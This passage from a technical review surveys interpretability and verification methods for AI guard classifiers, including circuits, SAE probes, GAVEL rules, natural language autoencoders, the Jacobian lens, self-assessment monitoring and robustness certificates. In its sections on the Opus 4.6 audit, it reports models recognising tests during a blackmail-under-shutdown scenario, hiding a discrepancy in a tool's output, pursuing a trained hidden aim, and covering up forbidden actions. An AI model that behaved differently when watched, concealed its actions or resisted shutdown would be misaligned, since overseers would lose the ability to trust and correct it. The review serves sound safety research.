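| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match real causal effects? | Correlation between a component's score and the effect of replacing its output |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
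| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | The two ratios above, and the effect on other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand the model better with the explanation? | Gain in their accuracy at predicting its behaviour |

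Completeness has a looser meaning here than in the 2022 tests, and minimality is not one of the five. Paraphrases seem especially useful for checking explanations of safety verdicts. If the circuit behind the verdict on the dog question stops mattering when the user rewords the question, it explains that one verdict but little about how the guard treats such requests.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to compare each circuit with random sets of components of the same size and to report failures, because published work often relies on hand-picked examples. They also admit that the proposed measures aren't the only reasonable ones, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that running every test may take too many resources for large studies.

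### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

An explanation that passes strict tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for other explanations that pass, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call the problem *non-identifiability*, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters the data can't uniquely determine.

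The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simple logic can do this in more than one way. For example, the network could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and return 1 if either holds. The question is which method the network uses, and where in the network the computation happens.

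Méloux and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in those circuits with a logical operation that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labellings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations for the network.

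This test may have been too easy, since a circuit only had to produce the right output. The researchers also ran a causal test in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To check a match, they intervened on those neurons and on the corresponding values in the algorithm, then compared the outputs. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

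The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the two main replies. The first is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Wu and colleagues had made this argument in an earlier dispute, after Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Physics also has rival formulations of mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

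This reply works well for someone who wants to fix a particular fault, but less well for someone who wants assurance about new inputs. XOR has only four basic input combinations, so a test can cover all of them. No one can list every request that a guard model might receive, so two circuits that agree on all the tested requests may disagree on the next one.

The second reply is that toy networks have spare capacity, whereas a large language model has to do so many things that it may have less room for alternatives. The result for several tasks gives this some support. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings may not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

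Work on larger models hasn't shown that yet. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched. Attempts to locate a model's safety behaviour have also given different results. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* identifies about 5% of neurons as responsible, based on patching experiments. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* attributes it to less than 1% of all parameters, mostly in the attention layers. The two papers use different search methods, so both could be right about what they measured, but an auditor would still have two different answers about where safety is located.

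The first of these locations isn't specific to safety either. An earlier version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), reports that the neurons important for safety overlap considerably with those important for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern that helpfulness training produces made the models less safe.

### Features and neurons as detectors

In a 2025 study of 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE-based probes to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement, although the probes outperformed the ordinary methods on some individual tasks. If features capture what a network represents, a classifier built from them might outperform a plain probe, especially when training data are poor. The study therefore included small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and distribution shift, all of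 which the researchers had expected to favour SAE features.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result that year on a task closer to safety classification, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit it, but did clearly worse than a linear probe on prompts unlike the training data, where the probe was nearly perfect. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

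This makes sense because a plain probe can use everything in the activation, whereas the SAE discards whatever it fails to reconstruct. Features may still be worth using for explanation despite the extra missed cases, since a verdict based on 20 features that people can inspect is easier to question than one based on thousands of unlabelled numbers.

Single neurons involve a similar trade-off, since the ones Shone and Dunlap chose as detectors usually performed worse than trained classifiers. Neurons did better at steering a model, where adding a neuron's output direction to the activations worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in specially trained models.

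The difference may come from how Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B looks polysemantic because it responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

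The causal role of a neuron like this is easy to understand, but the neuron would be a terrible detector of hacking because it would also flag Bible study.

If neurons are interpretable, researchers could trace a classifier's decision directly through them, without a transcoder or the unexplained error it leaves. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, then built a method for tracing circuits through neurons (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain in a few words (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*).

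In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, their colleague at Goodfire, disputes the superposition explanation. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the early image network to its architecture and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

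inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, tests one part of this picture. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the most active neurons for each token in one Qwen model, about 7.8% of those in the blocks they tested, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. The reply measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing a verdict through a larger model may therefore have many more neurons to read, even if each is perfectly clear.

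### Rules over named activation patterns

Researchers can also choose the concepts an explanation will use and train detectors for them. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajashan and colleagues, 2026) defined 23 *cognitive elements*, including "threaten", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools". For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote example texts. The researchers then told the monitored model to revise these texts while thinking about that element, and recorded its activations as it did so. They trained a small network on these recordings to detect which elements are present as the model writes.

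An engineer then writes rules over the elements. The rule for phishing is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

If the model drafts an email that tells the reader to click a link, "create content" and "click or enter" both appear, and the rule fires. The engineer can see which rule matched and which tokens triggered each element. The engineer can also change the policy by editing the rule, without retraining, as long as the elements the edited rule needs already exist.

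The match explains the last step of the verdict exactly, but that step relies on a trained detector with all the weaknesses of a probe. If the detector misclassifies a firm reminder as a threat, the record will wrongly show a threat.

Still, people can find a written rule's faults by reading it, whereas no one could find the equivalent faults by reading a probe's weights. A dentist's email asking patients to click a link and confirm an appointment appears to satisfy the phishing rule. The election rule requires only "create content" and "electoral politics", so it seems to cover any writing about elections, although its stated target is propaganda. In the experiments, an element usually counted wherever it appeared in a conversation, so two elements from unrelated requests could together satisfy a rule.

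Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on nine kinds of misuse, using conversations that the model Mistral-7B processed. The harmless conversations covered closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed.

| | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | Under 1% |
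| Activation classifier trained on the misuse categories | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |

These figures probably overstate GAVEL's performance, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, and the team set the detection thresholds on misuse conversations from the same source. On conversations from two public collections, GAVEL flagged 0.8% in one and 8.8% in the other. The second rate would be far too high for most products. By comparison, Anthropic's two-stage system flagged 0.05% of its live traffic.

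Other results are more encouraging. GAVEL's example texts were in English, but it caught 97% of tax scams in Spanish and 98% in Mandarin, compared with 86% in English. When a model worked self-promotion into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73% of cases, while GPT-4, reading the text, detected 24%. GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on plainly worded violations. GAVEL adds about 0.6% to the model's time per token. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reported that the method would appear at the Black Hat security conference and described it as still a research project.

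### The dispute over complete reverse engineering

GAVEL can be useful without anyone knowing how Mistral-7B works. Many interpretability researchers originally wanted a full account of a network's mechanisms, which would let people check the network as they might check a program. Two of the best-known teams have since moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, announced its change of course in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures progress by results. Researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends new methods only once these have failed. The team still allows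 curiosity-driven work, but limits the time spent on it and checks it against a proxy task.

One reason is that simple methods kept outperforming complex ones. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where plain steering worked better than complex methods. The other reason is pessimism about the original goal. After interviewing Nanda in September 2025, Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours reported that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that models are too messy for people to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees.

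Anthropic's team followed a year later, with more emphasis on urgency. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A complete account of the network, if one is ever produced, would come too late for those investigations.

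Complete reverse engineering still has many supporters. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs almost never come with a plan for their use, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have supplied one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to requiring every method to beat less resource-intensive ones that never look inside the model, because the methods that survive will be those that improve the metric, whether or not they produce understanding.

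That objection has some merit for safety classifiers. An operator who compared only detection rates would choose the plain probe over the SAE and might never learn that the probe was responding to phrasing. But the remedy for that fault was a better set of test prompts, which did not require explaining the whole network.

Cammarata answers the pessimists most directly. He thinks people can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and he expects researchers to run experiments on neurons and circuits "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing much of the work. If he is right, the amount of labour matters less than it did when Nanda gave his interview. But more labour alone would not solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found, because they searched their small network exhaustively and still had thousands of explanations left.

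## Putting a layer's content into words

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of features, but a researcher has to work out what each feature means. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 skip this step and turn an activation directly into words. An investigator could use them to read what a guard model's activations represented about a request just before its verdict. Asking a model for its reasons takes less compute, and Anthropic now does that on live traffic too.

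### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the first method, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text.

The work falls to two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers put the activation there in place of the token's usual numbers. The verbalizer then writes four or five short descriptions, under 500 tokens in all. The *activation reconstructor* reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. For an activation h and a text z, the error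 is

error = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output closer to h. Nobody can nudge a word slightly towards a better word, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead: it writes descriptions, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

A verbalizer writes nonsense if it hasn't been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. So the NLA's style, and perhaps some of its content, initially came from Claude's guesses about another model's internal processing. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

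To report how well an NLA does, the team uses the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error / average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If that average squared distance is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

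Training rewards the verbalizer for text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a guard's activation for "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" is (0.8, 0.6). From the text "a request to harm an animal", the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 0.08. If the verbalizer adds "the user mentions antifreeze", the reconstruction moves to (0.7, 0.7) and the error falls to 0.02. The user never mentioned antifreeze, but training favours the false claim because the word suggests poison, which the activation does encode.

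Real NLAs behave much like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check its claims against the texts. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source from the right dynasty, but the passage didn't mention that source. When the team deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those related to the passage did more damage than removing unrelated ones. These results are averages over noisy data, so the effect of a deletion on the reconstruction is not a reliable test of whether any single sentence is true.

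The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions improved. The explanations did become more informative on tests where the researchers knew what an activation should encode, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%.

The two models might also have developed a private code, for example one in which the order of the descriptions carried information that no human reader would notice. To test this, the team shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only a little each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

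Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the prompt. Anyone can look up whether a prompt mentions antifreeze, but not whether the model had inferred that the user wanted revenge. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might add a motive when the activation encodes only a dog and poison. A linear probe cannot invent a motive in this way, though it can mislead in others.

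Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA texts for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since true claims recurred more often in their tests. They can also edit a text and see how the model's output changes. Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit in the NLA's text to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two reconstructed activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

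### An unspoken suspicion in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. One test checks whether the model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not resort to blackmail, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test. But the NLA's text for the same transcript included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

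If the model recognised a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. There is no record of what a model has recognised, so the team couldn't check the sentence directly. Instead, they changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and a grader marked the transcript if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

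Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test recognition in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. In real conversations on Claude's website, the rate was below 1%. The team then steered Opus 4.6 towards a direction taken from prompts that told it that it was being tested, which raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried. Steering away from that direction lowered the rate. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, but several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

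The steering result is the least persuasive of these, because the researchers added the signal themselves and then detected it. It shows that an NLA can detect this signal, but not that the model produces it on its own. The comparison with real use is better evidence, but test questions also differ from ordinary conversation in style, so an NLA might be responding to exam-like wording. The realistic rewrites address that concern, but their effect was modest.

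This evidence supports using the NLA as a rough gauge across many transcripts, but it supports the sentence about Kyle's scenario only indirectly. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did. Even tokens right beside a written suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it. An investigator therefore can't conclude much when an NLA's explanations don't mention something.

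Anthropic has since tried to score whether the suspicion also affected what the model did. The forum writer cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge model now rates each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The writer complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour. That complaint seems fair, since a judge's opinion that a readout and a choice are connected is no substitute for removing the awareness and seeing whether the choice changes.

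In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model during some safety tests. Deleting these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

### The Jacobian lens

Those words came from the *Jacobian lens*, which describes an activation with a ranked list of words instead of sentences. It improves on the *logit lens*, a method from 2020. A transformer's final step is to multiply its last activation by a fixed matrix W, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. As *J-Lens* points out, this assumes the earlier layer already represents things the same way the last layer does.

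The Jacobian lens translates the early activation first. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per small change in one number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for an activation at token t and the final activations at t and every later token t′, then averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), with t′ ≥ t

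word scores for an activation h = W × norm(J h)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into proportions without changing their order.

The averaging matters because a concept can have an unusual effect in any one prompt. In the dog question, a representation of poison might mainly push the model towards saying "Sorry". Averaging over a thousand varied prompts tends to cancel these unusual effects and leave the representation's general tendency to make the model say "poison" or something close to it, now or later.

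Apart from the rescaling, each word's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, like a probe's score. Suppose the lens weights are (2, −1) for "danger" and (−1, 1) for "recipe". The activation (1.5, 0.5) then scores 2.5 for "danger" and −1 for "recipe". The lens is in effect a ready-made probe for every word in the vocabulary, with weights that come from the model's later layers instead of labelled examples. It doesn't use a second language model, which could add details that aren't in the activation. But the lens produces a list of words without grammar, so if "danger", "poison" and "dog" score highest, the list could fit either a plan to kill a dog or a request for help saving one.

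The lens's lists are also mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next token. The basic version misses concepts that take more than one token to write. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens finds the variables in a computation but shows little about how the model computes them.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight in the average, including positions whose sensitivities are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each group. In practice this mostly means discarding the bad groups. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words and traces effects backwards using a different method, taken from another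 variant called the R-lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to apply.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey judge a lens by whether it reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands, a good lens should rank "Japan" highly, because the model needs it to reach the answer even though it appears in neither the question nor the answer. In work they describe as preliminary, they found the J++ lens more reliable by this standard than both earlier versions. The overview *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing such lenses. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, so the method may not suit every model.

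The Mount Fuji question is a good test because its writer knows the missing step. Nobody knows in advance which intermediate steps lead to a guard's verdict, so doing well on such questions is some reason to trust a lens, but it doesn't test the lens on guard verdicts.

### Asking the model for its reason

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a much simpler source of explanations. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also explains in one sentence what led to the assessment. This takes little extra computation because the results of processing the conversation are already in memory.

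On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure only how well its flags agree with the stronger classifier's, including any mistakes that classifier makes. They don't test the sentence that comes with the flag.

Suppose Claude flags the dog question and writes, "The user asks how to poison a neighbour's pet." This explanation is true, would justify the flag, and lets a reviewer act in seconds, but the flag may have depended entirely on the word "poison". Claude might write an equally sensible-sounding reason after flagging the question from the owner whose dog has eaten rat poison.

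A language model writes one token at a time, and a later token can't influence an earlier one. In Anthropic's description, the explanation comes last. If Claude writes the items in that order, it has settled the flag before it starts the explanation, so the explanation can at best describe what caused the flag.

Training gives Claude little incentive to describe the reason for its assessment correctly. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Claude first learned from model assessments written by the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Reinforcement learning then scored it on valid formatting, the flag, the category of harm, the subcategory, whether it had refused, and how close its priority score came to Mythos Preview's. It was not scored on whether its reason was true. The article also puts an assessment at about ten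 tokens, which leaves little room for a sentence alongside the other items, so Claude may not write a reason every time.

This may not matter much for Anthropic's purposes. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% when used to block attacks as they happened. The company instead runs it in the background and groups the flags by customer each night for its safety staff. To decide which accounts to open first, the staff need an accurate summary of each conversation, but not the cause of each flag.

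There is some evidence that the representations a model uses to explain itself can also guide its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations that nobody interrupted. Using the lens, they found representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those conversations, and removing these representations largely undid the improvement. Self-reports are therefore worth collecting, although a particular report can still be wrong.

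Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA to asking the model a follow-up question for two reasons. A model that answers a question can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't drawn at the time, whereas the verbalizer receives only a single activation. A deceptive model might also lie in its answer. They suggest, but haven't shown, that the verbalizer would be more honest because its training rewards a full description of the activation.

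### From a readable text to evidence about one verdict

These texts are most clearly useful for suggesting what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the reply began, which led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the data and found such examples. In another exercise, AI auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA identified the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, and those with other tools did so in under 3%. Texts from an NLA just before the middle of the model referred to the aim, but texts from one two-thirds of the way through did not.

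To explain why a guard flagged the dog question, an investigator would need a text that comes from the guard's own activations, not the chat model's. NLAs seem to work on fine-tuned relatives of the model they were built for, which would help with guards made from ordinary language models, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. Even a plausible text might not explain the verdict, so the investigator should also run the NLA on the question about rat poison. If "a request to harm an animal" also appears there, and the guard let that question through, the phrase can't explain why the verdicts differed.

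The investigator then has to intervene, for example by changing "harm" to "help" in the text, steering the guard along the resulting difference, and checking whether the verdict changes more often than it does with a random direction. The team tried something similar on Opus 4.6 with a prompt that asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. After the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A failed edit would also be hard to interpret, since even the simple change from rabbit to mouse worked only about half the time.

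An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a 1,000-token conversation means generating about half a million tokens. That takes too much computation to do for all traffic, but it is feasible for a few disputed verdicts.

One case from the Opus 4.6 audit comes fairly close to what an investigator would need. A user asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a calculating tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with features for an answer ending in 91 outweighing those for one ending in 92. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the team interpreted as the model registering the mismatch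 without planning to deceive. An auditor would care more about this second interpretation, but the team had only the NLA's texts as evidence for it.

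## Mathematical certificates for the last layer of a classifier

Unlike an explanation of why a guard flagged one request, a certificate might show what the guard will do with the next one, because a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. But someone first has to specify those inputs, which is harder for text than for images.

### Why guarantees for images fit text poorly

Researchers developed most of these proofs for image classifiers, after finding that changes too small for a person to see could make a network misclassify an image. The proofs usually guarantee *robustness*. A classifier is robust at an input x, with radius ε, if it assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of x.

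For a linear probe, the largest such radius is easy to compute. The example probe from earlier, with weights (2, −1) and a bias of −1, gives the activation (1.5, 0.5) a raw score of 1.5. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, √5, gives 0.67, which is the distance from that activation to the boundary, so no smaller change can alter the verdict. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a guarantee shows a verdict is stable but not that it is correct. If the activation came from a harmless detective story, the same calculation would guarantee a false alarm there and at every point within that distance.

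"Nearby" has a useful meaning for images because a photograph still shows the same thing after each pixel changes slightly. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way. "How do I feed my neighbour's dog?" and "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" differ by one word, while a question that shares no words with either may ask for the same thing as one of them. A researcher can instead draw a region around the numbers that represent a text, but almost every point in that region corresponds to no text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the *embedding gap*.

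One of Casadio and colleagues' tasks was to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, a question that some laws may require it to answer truthfully. Smaller regions made the proofs easier but contained fewer real sentences, so the guarantee covered less of what users might write. A region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. When they used a language model to rephrase one of these questions, it produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If both questions fall inside the region, a proof that the classifier gives them the same label is also a proof that it mislabels one of them.

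Casadio and colleagues reworded each sentence in many ways and drew a tight box around the resulting representations. These boxes were easier to verify than regions of a fixed radius and captured more unseen rewordings. The verified networks had only about 10,000 parameters and read sentence representations computed by a larger model, which the proofs did not cover.

The region can also be defined in the text itself. OECD's *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, an entry in a catalogue of tools, describes a defence called erase-and-check. It protects against text appended to a harmful request by deleting tokens from the end one at a time and running a safety filter on each shortened version. If the added text is no longer than a stated limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the system flags the longer request whenever the filter would have flagged the original.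 This proof works for any filter, but it doesn't cover rewording, and the system still misses whatever the filter misses.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

A proof about a chosen region of inputs to a guard model has to track that region through every layer. *Interval bound propagation* gives each input number a lowest and a highest possible value, then computes a range for everything the network calculates from those numbers. These ranges always contain every possible value, but they can be far too wide because the method ignores how the numbers depend on one another.

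For example, if u lies between 1 and 2, then so does 3 − u, and the method bounds their product between 1 and 4. The product actually stays between 2 and 2.25, because one factor falls as the other rises, so the next layer starts from a range twelve times as wide as the true one.

Attention involves many such products. An attention head multiplies numbers from two tokens to set how much one takes from the other, and after the first layer, changing a single word can affect both factors. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for verifying these networks. The method replaces the intervals with linear bounds, which track how each number depends on the changed word.

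The models tested were small transformers that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the average distance one word's representation could move while the verdict provably stayed the same. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the verdict when swapped in.

| Layers | Proved with intervals | Proved with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the verdict |
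|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.07 | 1.09 |

The deeper models were no more fragile by this measure, since the nearest such word stayed about as far away, but the proofs got weaker. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly.

Progress since then has been slow. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tightened the bounds on products and certified distances up to 3.6 times larger than Shi and colleagues' method could. Their deepest model had six layers, compared with 32 in Llama Guard 3 8B, and they still changed only one word at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs that run through all 12 layers of GPT-2, but in one setting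 a loose bound made the method fail on half of 50 cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that ranges carried through attention and MLP layers often become too wide to be useful.

Some researchers instead limit how strongly the whole network can amplify a change. If the output never moves more than L times as far as the input, a single run of the network gives both a verdict and a radius around the input within which that verdict holds. This works for image networks designed to have a small, known L. Standard attention has no fixed L; according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

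*Randomised smoothing* runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. This yields a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, without following the classifier's computation. Casadio and colleagues list language models of up to about a billion parameters certified this way, with thousands of noisy copies per input. The guarantees cover small edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, but not every way of asking how to harm an animal.

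### Finding the lowest score in a box

Kezins and colleagues avoid the depth problem by analyzing only the last step of each guard model, which works exactly like a linear probe on one token's final activation. They draw a box around the final activations of known harmful texts, with each side spanning the range of one coordinate across those texts. The classifier must flag every point in the box as harmful.

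To check this, they find the lowest score in the box. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lower and upper limits for the i-th number. The lowest raw score is

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + min(w₂l₂, w₂u₂) + … + b

and the box passes if σ(z_min) is above the threshold.

The term wᵢxᵢ is smallest when xᵢ is at its lower limit if the weight wᵢ is positive or zero, and at its upper limit if wᵢ is negative. The limits on each xᵢ don't depend on the others, so all the terms can take their smallest values at the same point, a corner of the box. No other point has a lower raw score or, because the sigmoid always rises with the raw score, a lower final score. So if the classifier fires at that corner, it fires everywhere in the box.

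If the classifier doesn't fire at the corner, the corner is a counterexample, because it belongs to the box. The test is therefore exact, unlike the bounds for deep networks, which can fail to prove a true claim. It also takes very little computation and applies to any linear probe that reads a single activation.

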